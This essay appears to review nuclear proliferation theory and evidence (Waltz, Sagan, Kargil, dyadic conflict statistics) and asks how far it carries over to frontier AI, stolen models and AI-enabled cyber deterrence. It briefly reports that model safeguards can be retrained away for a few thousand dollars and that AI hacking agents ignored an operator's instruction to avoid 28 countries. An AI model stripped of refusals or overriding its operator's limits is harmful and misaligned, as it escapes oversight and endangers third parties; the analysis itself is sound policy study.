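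With pathogens, attackers and defenders benefit less equally from the same information, because instructions for making a virus do not protect anyone from it. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can control some of these whether or not AI supplied the instructions. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is more worried. He doubts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence between great powers, and sees a larger threat in individuals and small groups gaining the means to kill large numbers of people.

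### Stopping the spread or adapting to it

People who see AI as a weapon tend to favour nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get dangerous capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues propose doing this by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights, and building safeguards into the models.

Toner accepts that AI misuse could be catastrophic but thinks indefinite nonproliferation will fail to prevent it. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Toner asks readers to imagine that each year a nuclear bomb needed less uranium, at a lower level of enrichment. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Inspectors could at first watch a few mines and factories, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

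Toner would instead treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability as an "adaptation buffer" in which defenders can prepare. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread a little or by forecasting the capability earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already made a broader case for reducing the harm done by a given spread of AI, since controlling the spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that nonproliferation makes societies brittle, because a single leak defeats a defence that relies on keeping the weights secret, and many products share the same flaws if only a few companies can build the models.

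In 2026 the buffer lasted about five months, the time GLM-5.3 took to match Mythos Preview. Toner was right that restricting one model would not contain the capability for long, but five months is short for a hospital that has to test every software change. If organizations repair half of the remaining flaws every three months, about 31 per cent are still open after five months and about 10 per cent after ten. A state that steals the model on its first day finds all of them open. Guarding the weights is therefore part of adaptation, even for someone who expects the capability to spread anyway.

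The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Toner supports short delays and says that stopping China from stealing American frontier models fits that approach. Chip controls are also more realistic against a state trying to train at the frontier, which needs an enormous data centre, than against a terrorist with eight chips in a basement. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They reject restriction as the main defence because keeping it up would require ever more government control over what people may publish and build. Their alternative, resilience, would also require a lot from governments, including money, laws and cooperation among many agencies, and they admit that the US government has a poor record at this sort of work.

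### What a poor analogy can still do

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and argues against dropping the comparison despite the many differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Many of these works include lessons drawn from the ways the comparison fails. For example, scholars who compared AI competition with the nuclear arms race largely concluded that AI is too general for "arms race" to describe the whole competition.

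Hatz finds two other uses for nuclear history. One is as a source of warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to lock in the American lead, and a rival might see an American plan for AI the same way. The other is to make bold ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once debated handing the most dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

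Hatz's conclusion is sensible, but the choice of works reviewed favours it. Hatz searched for works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory. Most of the remaining writers presumably thought the comparison worth making. The review is therefore good evidence of how people use the analogy, but weak evidence that it leads them to better policies.

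### Three cases

An insurance company that uses a frontier model to sort claims is a plain example of diffusion. The importance of this use depends on how many claims the model handles, how often it errs and what the staff do with the time they save. A list of AI owners that included the company would show none of this.

Someone who obtains the weights of the same model can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the computing cost of doing this to Zhipu's latest model at a few thousand dollars. A measure of diffusion would barely change, since the retraining adds one copy to a technology already in wide use. "Proliferation" describes the change better, because someone can now do a dangerous thing that almost everyone else would prefer they could not. But the retraining adds no skill, so a model that lacked useful hacking knowledge would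 still be useless to a hacker.

Counting owners doesn't work as a way to track the spread of AI models. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that when a model runs on local hardware, outsiders can no longer detect misuse or verify what the model is for. Once a model is published, anyone with enough chips may have it, so the event to watch is the release.

American companies' adoption of Chinese open-weight models is harder to classify. House chairmen John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino call it a security risk in their November report. They looked most closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One model helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another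 summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls (IANS, 2026, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, so much of this use would not show up in spending figures.

In terms of diffusion, the companies found a cheap tool that worked and used more of it. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who call the inquiry political and say it will raise costs for American firms and consumers. The chairmen draw a comparison with the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought their network equipment because it was affordable, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to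 remove it.

The lawmakers fear dependence, and "proliferation" is a poor name for that. A state that worries about proliferation fears what others have become able to do, whereas these lawmakers worry about what their own companies are adopting. Airbnb gains no power to attack anyone by summarizing complaints about holiday flats. The case also shows that diffusion can be unwelcome, at least to a government that distrusts the supplier.

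The chairmen also worry about proliferation, because anyone can download a model that builds cyberattacks. They cite press reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool containing a DeepSeek model. Remedies for dependence and proliferation can conflict. Barring Chinese models from federal contract work, as the chairmen recommend, would reduce dependence but would not stop a hacker abroad from downloading one. They want the United States to develop competitive open-weight models so that firms need not choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, a concern that the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) also stresses. That would further reduce dependence, but if users can strip the safeguards from Chinese weights for a few thousand dollars, they can probably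 do the same to American ones, and a highly capable American release could add to proliferation.

### Which parts of the Waltz–Sagan debate need a weapon

Waltz's and Sagan's arguments depend on the weapon to different degrees.

| Part of the argument | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Waltz: a few surviving warheads can do unacceptable damage | A weapon whose effects the attacker can foresee and fear |
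| Waltz: small forces are easy to hide | A weapon that a state can hide and still use |
| Waltz: gradual spread gives states time to learn | Any dangerous technology that spreads slowly enough |
| Sagan: a state may attack while its rival is still building | A belief that the rival's technology will shift the balance of power |
| Sagan: militaries may leave their retaliatory forces exposed | A weapon meant for retaliation |
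| Sagan: organizations have accidents and misuse what they hold | A dangerous technology run by an organization |

Waltz's assumptions that states look after themselves and that their rulers weigh the consequences of their actions hold for almost any technology. But his conclusion that war becomes unlikely also depends on the damage nuclear weapons can do, and AI may not threaten the kind of damage that deters an attack. If AI is mainly a general-purpose technology, its holders become richer and more skilled without becoming too dangerous to attack, and most of the reason for optimism about its spread disappears.

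Sagan's pessimism loses less than the optimists' case does if AI is not treated as a weapon. Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents largely from civilian systems such as nuclear power stations and chemical plants, so Sagan's argument about accidents also applies to an AI company that has no weapons. His argument about preventive attack requires only a government that expects to be weaker later, and Ding's account of how technology changes national power would give a government grounds to expect that. But Sagan could take for granted that one accident with a warhead might destroy a city, while a pessimist about AI has to show how an organization's mistake could do harm on that scale.

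## What the nuclear record shows

Anyone who applies Waltz's or Sagan's argument to AI assumes that it held up for nuclear weapons. Political scientists have had about eighty years of nuclear history on which to test both arguments, and they still disagree. Wars between well-armed states are so rare that the treatment of a single case, or the choice of statistical method, can change the answer.

### Counting wars between pairs of states

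In most of the statistical studies, each observation is a pair-year, meaning two states in a given year, such as India and Pakistan in 1999 or Botswana and Costa Rica in 1999. For each pair-year, researchers record whether the two states fought and how many of them had nuclear weapons. They then use regression to estimate how much nuclear weapons change the odds of fighting, controlling for other influences such as distance and military strength.

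Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found support for both optimists and pessimists. The odds of war dropped steeply when both states had nuclear weapons, but war and lesser military disputes both became more likely when only one did. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, point out that earlier work implies two nuclear states are some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war.

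That number is a product of the method. Rauchhaus's data contain 62 wars in about 455,000 pair-years in which at most one state had the bomb, and none in the 805 pair-years in which both did. Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, works badly when one group has no wars. Lowering the estimated risk for nuclear pairs always improves the fit slightly, so the estimate keeps falling until the software stops, and a figure in the millions mostly reflects where it stopped.

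Non-nuclear pairs of states fought about one war in every 7,300 pair-years. At that rate, the 805 pair-years for nuclear pairs would produce 0.11 wars, so we should expect to see none even if nuclear weapons had no effect. But most non-nuclear pairs, like Botswana and Costa Rica, have no quarrel and could hardly reach each other if they did. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, scored conflict between pairs of states from 1954 to 2010 on a scale from 0 to 6. Nuclear pairs averaged 0.25 and non-nuclear pairs 0.01. If nuclear pairs were also 25 times as prone to war, we should expect about 2.7 wars, and the chance of seeing none would be around 6 per cent. The multiplier is only an illustration, since the scale includes clashes well short of war. The absence of war between nuclear pairs can therefore be unremarkable or fairly good evidence for Waltz, depending on which states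 they are compared with.

When Bell and Miller redid the analysis with other methods, pairs of nuclear states were no longer significantly less likely to fight wars, and they were neither more nor less prone to smaller clashes. Pairs with only one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but no more war. Bell and Miller think low-level conflict increases because states widen their interests after getting the bomb.

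Their result doesn't prove that the bomb makes no difference to war, because the data include so few wars that they are compatible with both a large effect and none. They handled the absence of wars between nuclear states with a "penalized" estimator. In the simplest case, the common version of this estimator amounts to adding half an observation to each cell of the table. Half a war in 806 pair-years is a rate four and a half times higher than that of the other pairs, so nuclear states appear more prone to war even though they fought no wars with each other. *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2017) warns that the default correction often shrinks estimates more than even a highly sceptical researcher would choose, and makes them look too precise.

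Pair-years are also less independent than the models assume. *A Critique of Dyadic Design* (2015) points out that Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 because Germany had invaded Poland, yet a standard model treats the two decisions as unrelated. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) revisits a classic study of military disputes with 39,988 pair-years and finds that allowing for such links can make some standard errors about ten times larger. An estimate that seemed to be five standard errors from zero would then be only half a standard error away, and chance could easily produce a result that close to zero.

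### Which states seek the bomb

Nuclear states get into more conflicts than other states, but the cause may be the rivalries that led them to seek nuclear weapons, not the weapons themselves. India and Pakistan had fought three wars by 1971, long before both had nuclear weapons, while New Zealand has no such enemy and has never built a bomb.

Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, tried to correct for this with instrumental variables. An instrumental variable affects whether a state gets the bomb but has no other influence on whether it fights, and the method uses only the part of proliferation that this variable explains. They found that nuclear weapons raise a state's diplomatic status without much changing whether it fights. The estimate for status, measured by how readily other states recognize it, was 0.168 with a standard error of 0.033,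 and a later team that reran Gartzke and Jo's data and code got the same number. The finding about fighting is harder to trust because good instruments are scarce. Wealth and industry, for example, affect a state's ability to fight as well as its ability to build a bomb.

An analysis in Good Authority, a political science site, compared the military disputes of the nine states that had acquired nuclear weapons by 2001 before and after they got them. Six (China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Britain) had fewer disputes per year afterwards. The Soviet Union and South Africa had more, though the Soviet comparison rests on only four years without the bomb. The United States has no earlier years in the data. After adjusting for economic size and for trends over time, the analyst found about half a dispute fewer per year, a result on the edge of statistical significance, and advised against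 putting much weight on it. A state may also rush to finish its bomb when tensions are at their worst, in which case its disputes might have declined anyway.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that other states are more careful with a nuclear state. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, looked at all international crises from 1945 to 2000. After allowing for selection, they found that opponents of nuclear states were slower to turn to serious violence, though crises were about as frequent as before. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023), a reanalysis of Bell and Miller's evidence, likewise finds that nuclear states are less often the targets of military disputes, while the evidence that the bomb emboldens its owners is weaker. This is roughly what Waltz means by deterrence, but it supports less than he concluded, because nuclear states may still attack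 others.

The effect may also change with time. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, found that new nuclear states were significantly more likely to answer a military challenge with one of their own, and that other states were more likely to answer their challenges in the same way. Both tendencies reversed with experience. An optimist can take this as evidence that states learn to live with the weapons, as Waltz expected, while a pessimist can point out that each new owner has to get through the early years first. Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012), in *Conventional Wisdom?*, found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it nears the bomb and drops once it has one. But there have been few nuclear states, and the experienced ones are mostly great powers, so it is hard to tell whether their behavior reflects experience or traits they had to begin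 with.

### Small wars between nuclear states

If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, either may feel free to start a smaller one. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. Glenn Snyder described it in 1965 with Europe in mind, where the Soviet Union might have invaded, assuming that the United States would never risk its own cities to stop it. Robert Jervis doubted that the paradox would make much difference, because an attacker could not be sure that a small war would stay small.

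A later model by Robert Powell, which Bailo and Goldsmith use as their guide, reaches a similar result. In this model, using more force improves a state's chance of winning a limited war but raises the risk that the war turns nuclear. India's conventional forces are much stronger than Pakistan's, but India cannot use them fully without a serious risk of nuclear war. This gives Pakistan, which cares more about Kashmir, room to start a small conflict. Snyder argues that small wars happen because escalation is unlikely, while Powell argues that they happen because escalation is likely enough to frighten the stronger side. People who cite the paradox seldom specify which version they mean, though the remedies conflict. Making escalation less likely would discourage small wars in Powell's version but encourage them in Snyder's.

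The main disputed case is the Kargil war. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later, Indian intelligence found what appeared to be Pakistani regular troops in mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. Indian soldiers and aircraft attacked them for almost two months, and more than 1,000 soldiers died in total. India kept its forces on its own side of the line, but its prime minister, Atal Vajpayee, told Washington that he might have to order attacks into Pakistan. American satellite images showed Indian tanks and heavy artillery preparing for an offensive in Rajasthan, far to the south. In July the Pakistani prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw.

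The year before Kargil, the political scientist Devin Hagerty had called it an "ironclad law" that nuclear states do not fight wars with each other. Sagan uses Kargil to refute this and to support his own account of why wars start. The Pakistani army planned carefully for tactical surprise but gave very little thought to how India or the rest of the world would react. Its senior officers apparently believed the nuclear balance let them act in Kashmir with impunity, a belief that civilian leaders held less strongly. At the height of the fighting, the army insisted there was no chance of full-scale war, while Sharif said he was trying to avoid a nuclear war. He may not have had a full briefing on the plan.

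Waltz thought Kargil confirmed his view of deterrence. He had written in 1981 that deterrence does not protect disputed land, and in later editions of the debate book he argued that it had still limited the violence at Kargil. In *Restraining Kargil*, Gerchicoff (2013) applies the same reasoning to the war in detail and concludes that nuclear deterrence best explains why the fighting never became a full-scale war. Sagan partly agrees, accepting that nuclear weapons made both governments cautious about using conventional force.

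So Kargil refutes Hagerty's law but not Waltz's original claim. It is stronger evidence against his view that rulers weigh the costs, because Pakistan's planners seem hardly to have considered how India would respond. The aftermath also casts doubt on his view that states learn caution. According to Sagan, Pakistan's new military government thought Sharif had lost his nerve, while India's government believed its threats had forced Pakistan to withdraw. Each government could conclude that the other would back down next time.

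Even the cause of India's restraint at Kargil is uncertain. The historian Francis Gavin prefers to study such questions through documents rather than statistics, though two political scientists dispute this preference in Good Authority. But the testimony on Kargil is also inconclusive. Paul Kapur cites India's army chief, who said the government held back mainly to win international support. Sumit Ganguly replies that an angry public and a coming election would have outweighed world opinion, and infers that India feared Pakistan's bomb. Bailo and Goldsmith, who compare the two accounts, think there isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

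They tried instead to estimate what would have happened without the bomb. They used a method called synthetic control to compare India and Pakistan with a weighted mix of other hostile pairs. They chose the weights so that conflict in the mix matched conflict between India and Pakistan up to 1990, when they count Pakistan as having become a nuclear power. Egypt and Israel make up 56.5 per cent of the mix and Greece and Turkey 32.4 per cent, with small contributions from two Latin American pairs. After 1990, conflict between India and Pakistan jumped, while conflict in the mix hardly changed. Using the same method, they found no such rise for China and India after 1988, or for North Korea and the United States after 2006, though the last comparison covers only four years.

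The paradox therefore held in one case out of three, and that case is open to doubt. Egypt and Israel, which make up more than half of the twin, signed a peace treaty in 1979, so they had a reason to stay calm that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. An insurgency also broke out in Indian-held Kashmir in the late 1980s, at about the time Pakistan got the bomb. The conflict scale gives every war with at least 1,000 deaths the same top score for fatalities. The wars of 1965 and 1971 killed more people than Kargil, yet the five-year average was higher around 1999 because the years just before Kargil were more violent. Frequent clashes and less deadly wars are not obviously worse than long calm broken by larger wars.

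The paradox may fit the evidence better if we count indirect conflicts, in which a state fights its rival through others. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added these to the standard data and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in them. They think earlier results were mixed because researchers had overlooked these conflicts.

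India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir in April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck targets in Pakistani-held Kashmir and Pakistan's Punjab province, and the two sides exchanged air, missile and drone attacks until a ceasefire on 10 May. President Trump said the United States had stopped a nuclear conflict. But in Carnegie papers cited in the Nautilus Institute's *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century*, specialists on the two countries concluded that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought the other had.

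If they are right, the ceasefire is poor evidence that the world came close to nuclear war. It is not clear evidence for Waltz either, because deterrence can work without anyone making a threat, which makes it hard to tell from outside whether fear of the bomb or something else kept the fighting short. The location of the strikes is more informative. In 1999 India would not cross the Line of Control, but in 2025 it hit Punjab, which is undisputed Pakistani territory and so falls outside Waltz's exception for disputed land.

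### How little a peaceful record proves

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and in the 77 years since then it and its successor, Russia, have not fought a nuclear war with the United States. Suppose that the risk of such a war is the same every year, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of 77 years without a nuclear war is (1 − *p*)^77. To find the highest risk that the record cannot exclude at 95 per cent confidence, we set this chance equal to 5 per cent:

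(1 − *p*)^77 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/77) ≈ 0.038

A yearly risk of about 3.8 per cent is still just compatible with the record and would make a nuclear war within the next 25 years more likely than not.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no nuclear war in 77 years | Chance of at least one in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 46% | 22% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 62% |

The peaceful record of 77 years favours the lower figures, but only weakly. It is twice as likely under an annual risk of 0.1 per cent as under one of 1 per cent, so someone who began by thinking the two equally plausible should now give the lower one odds of two to one. The difference between those risks matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether more states should have the bomb.

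The assumption of a constant, independent risk is certainly false. October 1962 was more dangerous than an ordinary month in the 1990s, and a crisis in one year can make the next year more dangerous or safer. The 3.8 per cent is best read as a rough ceiling on the average risk over the whole period. The present risk could be well below the average if states learn, but new weapons or leaders could push it above. Near-accidents would help narrow the range because they give some idea of how often luck was needed.

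Bailo and Goldsmith count 44 pairs of nuclear states, with 1,115 pair-years up to 2010 and no nuclear war. Applied to all these pairs together, the same formula gives a tighter limit of about 0.27 per cent a year for each pair. But 25 of the pairs, including Britain and France, had no military conflict of any kind, so their record is almost no evidence about India and Pakistan. For India and Pakistan alone, 36 years without nuclear war since 1990 give a ceiling of about 8 per cent a year.

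A peaceful record also doesn't show what kept the peace. Waltz himself observed that the two superpowers had more reason to be content with the status quo than most earlier great powers, so they might have avoided war without the bomb. The superpowers also kept huge armies. Waltz's argument implies that nuclear states can stop matching their rivals' forces, but *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* recalls that NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional assault. The four books reviewed in *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023) likewise challenge the idea that mutual deterrence removes the pressure on states to compete. If those armies helped to prevent a war in Europe, then optimists credit the threat of punishment with some of what defence achieved.

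### What can be carried over to AI

Frontier AI has no comparable record. Even if we generously assume that rival states have had advanced models for three years without going to war over them, the same formula cannot rule out a yearly risk of 63 per cent. Optimists and pessimists about AI therefore have to argue from how the technology works and how its holders behave, because the absence of disaster so far is very weak evidence about the risk.

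The selection problem carries over to AI. A state is most likely to risk stealing a rival's model when it already expects trouble with that rival. If conflict follows, observers will be inclined to blame the stolen model, though some of the conflict would have happened without it. Observers could also make the opposite mistake and read too much into peace. If models spread by open release to dozens of states that have no quarrel with one another, years of peace among them will be little evidence of how the United States and China will behave, just as peace between Britain and France is little evidence of how India and Pakistan will behave over Kashmir.

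The best-supported finding, that opponents hesitate to attack a nuclear state, applies to frontier AI only if a model can threaten harm on a similar scale. Horowitz's finding depends less on destructive power, because any new capability can lead its owner and its rivals to misjudge how far they can push each other. But AI models change so often that their holders may never gain the kind of experience that calmed the older nuclear states.

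The stability–instability paradox is mainly useful for deciding where to look for trouble, because a study that counted only wars would classify some hostile relationships as peaceful. For example, two nuclear-armed rivals with frontier AI might avoid open war but still use their models to break into each other's networks, or supply the models to groups fighting on their behalf.

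## Whether frontier AI can deter by threatening punishment

A state that builds or steals a frontier model can use it to hurt a rival, but it is less clear that threatening to do so would deter the rival from attacking.

### What makes a weapon deter

Waltz never sets them out as a list, but his case for nuclear deterrence relies on three properties of the weapon.

The damage from nuclear weapons is vast, quick and easy to foresee. Waltz observes that countries risk war more readily when defeat would be distant and the damage limited, which is why he thinks conventional threats deter poorly. A country considering an attack on a nuclear-armed enemy can estimate the damage in advance, because the enemy can wreck at least as many cities as it can deliver warheads.

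Nuclear deterrence depends little on which side has more weapons. Waltz quotes the political scientist William Fox's early remark that with an absolute weapon "arguments based on relative advantage lose their point". In 1979 an analyst writing as Justin Galen doubted that China could deter the Soviet Union, because China had at most 160 missiles of uncertain accuracy and 80 obsolete bombers, and the Soviet Union had almost certainly located nearly all of them. Waltz replied that "nearly all" was not good enough, because a few surviving missiles might hit Russian cities and no political aim was worth that risk.

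A state with nuclear missiles also does not have to defeat its rival's weapons before using its own, so missiles did not become obsolete as older battleships did after *Dreadnought*. Waltz takes this point from the strategist Bernard Brodie: "Weapons that do not have to fight their like do not become useless" when better ones appear. The weapons must still be able to survive an attack, which for AI means protecting data centres, a separate problem.

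### How much harm a threat needs

Let *p* again be the chance of retaliation and *L* the loss it would cause. If *G* is now the gain that the attacker expects on average, the threat deters a cost-sensitive attacker when

*p* × *L* > *G*

A 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is enough to deter an action that would gain 20, because the expected loss is 50, but a 5 per cent chance of losing 50 is not, because the expected loss is 2.5.

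For a threat made with AI, *p* is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, decides to retaliate and succeeds in doing the damage. If the chances of these three steps are 80, 50 and 50 per cent, *p* is 20 per cent. A threatened loss of 1,000 would then amount to an expected loss of 200, still ten times the attacker's gain of 20, but a threatened loss of 50 would amount to an expected loss of 10, which is half the gain.

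Writers on cyber deterrence have worried most about identifying the attacker. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), gives the example of a theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase. Many people blamed Russia, but the US Justice Department later identified a criminal gang as the culprit. Nye still thinks governments can often identify an attacker well enough to deter it, because they can combine network evidence with ordinary espionage and an attacker never knows how well it has hidden.

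The problem also matters less for Waltz's question than for cybersecurity in general. A country doesn't need forensic experts to know who has invaded it. If it threatens to answer an invasion with a cyberattack, the main uncertainties are whether it would carry out the threat and how much the attack would hurt the invader.

### What a cyberattack could do

Hacking is the form of punishment that frontier models support most directly. Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Nuclear Bomb*, argues that Claude Mythos Preview marks the same kind of change as the atomic bomb, which let a state coerce others without first defeating them in battle. The model turned known software flaws into working exploits 72.4 per cent of the time, and when Krishnan wrote in April, defenders had repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws it had found. Krishnan is right that hackers can reach a power station without defeating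 an army, so cyberattacks share one of the features that made nuclear weapons suitable for punishment. Krishnan also accepts that this does not make the damage comparable.

Past cyberattacks have done modest damage by nuclear standards. Russia's NotPetya attack of 2017 was probably the most costly destructive cyberattack in history, at more than $10 billion, according to Ben Buchanan in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*. A 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid cut off about 225,000 customers for three to six hours. A government that badly wanted a neighbour's territory might accept either loss. Both attacks came before models could find and exploit software flaws by themselves, so they don't set an upper limit on the damage a state could do now.

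A more recent attack suggests that AI adds speed and breadth. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes how one operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management servers in August. The agents, which ran on a cheap open-weight model, broke into eleven organizations in the first 26 seconds of the main campaign, and the security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries. But half of the victims were schools, and breaking into a print server does far less harm than crippling a country. The agents also did not follow the operator's instruction to avoid 28 listed countries, so a government that retaliated this way might make new enemies.

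It is also hard for the punisher, and therefore for its enemy, to foresee what such an attack would do. Nye points out that attackers cannot be sure when a cyberattack will take effect, how long it will last or how far it will spread. The target may have repaired the flaw, or its network may differ from the copy on which the attackers practised. Russia attacked Ukraine's grid again in 2016 with a highly automated program called Crash Override, but according to Buchanan the power was out for only about an hour.

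In a war with a major power, the damage might build up slowly. Small Wars Journal (2026) predicts that AI-enabled hacking by an adversary such as China would show up as a system already under strain, not as a single strike. Wrong supply records and repeated network failures could matter a great deal to a general. But they resemble the "distant, limited, and problematic" damage that Waltz thought made conventional threats ineffective.

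An optimist could answer that uncertainty deters, as Waltz argued. But Waltz had in mind a ruler who does not know whether he will lose two cities or ten. A ruler threatened with a cyberattack might lose electricity for a month, for an afternoon or not at all, so if he already wants to attack, he can hope to lose nothing.

### Whether a better defending model could cancel the threat

Targets of AI hacking can often use AI themselves to find and repair their own flaws. The best evidence comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the large American technology firms that had access with Chinese and Russian ones that did not. Relative to the firms without access, those with it more than doubled their disclosures of flaws and disclosed about 150 per cent more high-impact flaws.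 They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

Defenders found many more flaws, but the number that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure did not change, so the share exploited fell by about two thirds. There is no evidence that attackers used the additional flaws. The model therefore probably left future attackers fewer flaws to exploit, while attackers at the time did about as well as before.

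A stolen model is less useful for deterring the country it was stolen from, because the developer still has the original. American firms could run it on their own software and find many of the flaws that the stolen copy would find. Owning a nuclear weapon, by contrast, doesn't help a state disable an enemy's identical weapon. The developer will also soon have a newer model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. If that pace continued, a stolen frontier model would have about an eighth of the newest model's cyber ability after a year.

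An old model can still do harm, however, because finding a flaw is quicker than getting everyone to fix it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned these fixes into exploits that worked after a single click, for roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can thus show attackers where to look, and a weaker model may be able to exploit the flaw before users install the update.

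The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* that operators of power plants and water systems often leave their software unchanged for years because the parts have to work together and one failure may cause others. Brodie's point still applies to a stolen model used against such systems.

An invented example shows how these two kinds of target affect deterrence. Suppose a newly stolen model lets its holder threaten a rival with a loss of 200, and the chance of retaliation is 25 per cent. The rival would gain 20 by attacking. Of the 200, 140 depends on flaws that the rival is repairing, and the repairs halve what remains of that 140 every three months. The other 60 comes from systems that nobody updates.

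| Months since the theft | Harm through repairable systems | Harm through neglected systems | Expected loss from retaliation | Does it exceed the gain of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 33 | Yes |
| 6 | 35 | 60 | 24 | Yes |
| 9 | 18 | 60 | 19 | No |
| 12 | 9 | 60 | 17 | No |

The threat stops deterring after a little more than eight months. A rival that foresees this can postpone its attack until the following year instead of challenging the threat, while the holder has to steal or develop a better model. A missile force also needs maintenance, but it can still destroy a city after the enemy acquires better missiles.

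If the neglected systems were worth 80 rather than 60, the threat would deter for as long as they stayed neglected. So in the long run, a stolen model's deterrent value depends less on how advanced it was when stolen than on how much of the rival's economy runs on equipment that its owners cannot or will not repair. The rival can reduce its dependence on this equipment by replacing old controllers or training staff to run plants by hand, though both cost money and take time.

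### Showing the threat without spoiling it

A threat can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) says, "Secret capabilities cannot deter." During the Cold War, the Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let satellites observe its bases. It lost little by doing so, because knowing about a missile did not enable the United States to stop it.

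Cyber weapons work by deception, so revealing one tends to ruin it. A state that describes a planned attack in enough detail to be believed also shows the target what to repair, but without those details the target cannot tell the threat from a bluff. Stuxnet, the malicious program that destroyed more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are much better for winning conflicts than for warning opponents. They allow some exceptions, such as an implant in hardware that the target cannot reach in time.

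A Belfer Center paper on cyber coercion proposes that a state could reveal one perishable technique to make its wider threat believable. Frontier AI makes this proposal more attractive than it was when Stuxnet was used, because a model can produce many exploits and its holder could reveal one while keeping the rest. Anthropic did something similar, without meaning to threaten anyone, when it announced Mythos Preview. A few striking examples persuaded people like Krishnan that the model could find thousands of flaws.

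But AI also helps the target to act on a vague warning. In October 2026 several groups using an OpenAI model found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Dan Lorenc, whose team shipped a fix, writes that the team heard on a Friday that something was coming in PHP and found the flaw independently that night (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *The Hackening*). A threat that named only the software at risk might likewise give the target enough information to find and fix the flaw, which would end the threat. And because several groups found the same flaw, none of them could have counted on being the only one to know about it, even if they had all said nothing.

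When asked whether Mythos would help a state send deterrent signals, Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, said that such a model might have "some brandishing value" because it raises its owner's status. But he expected a government that wanted to attack to keep its model quiet, so that nobody would look for the flaws it planned to exploit. He compared cyber operations to stacking the deck in a card game, because they change the situation without changing how the other side chooses to play.

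A thief has more reason than a developer to keep quiet about its model. Showing off a stolen model reveals the theft and tells the victim which of its own models to study for flaws. The thief could claim to have developed the model itself, but then the rival might doubt that the model was as good as the thief said.

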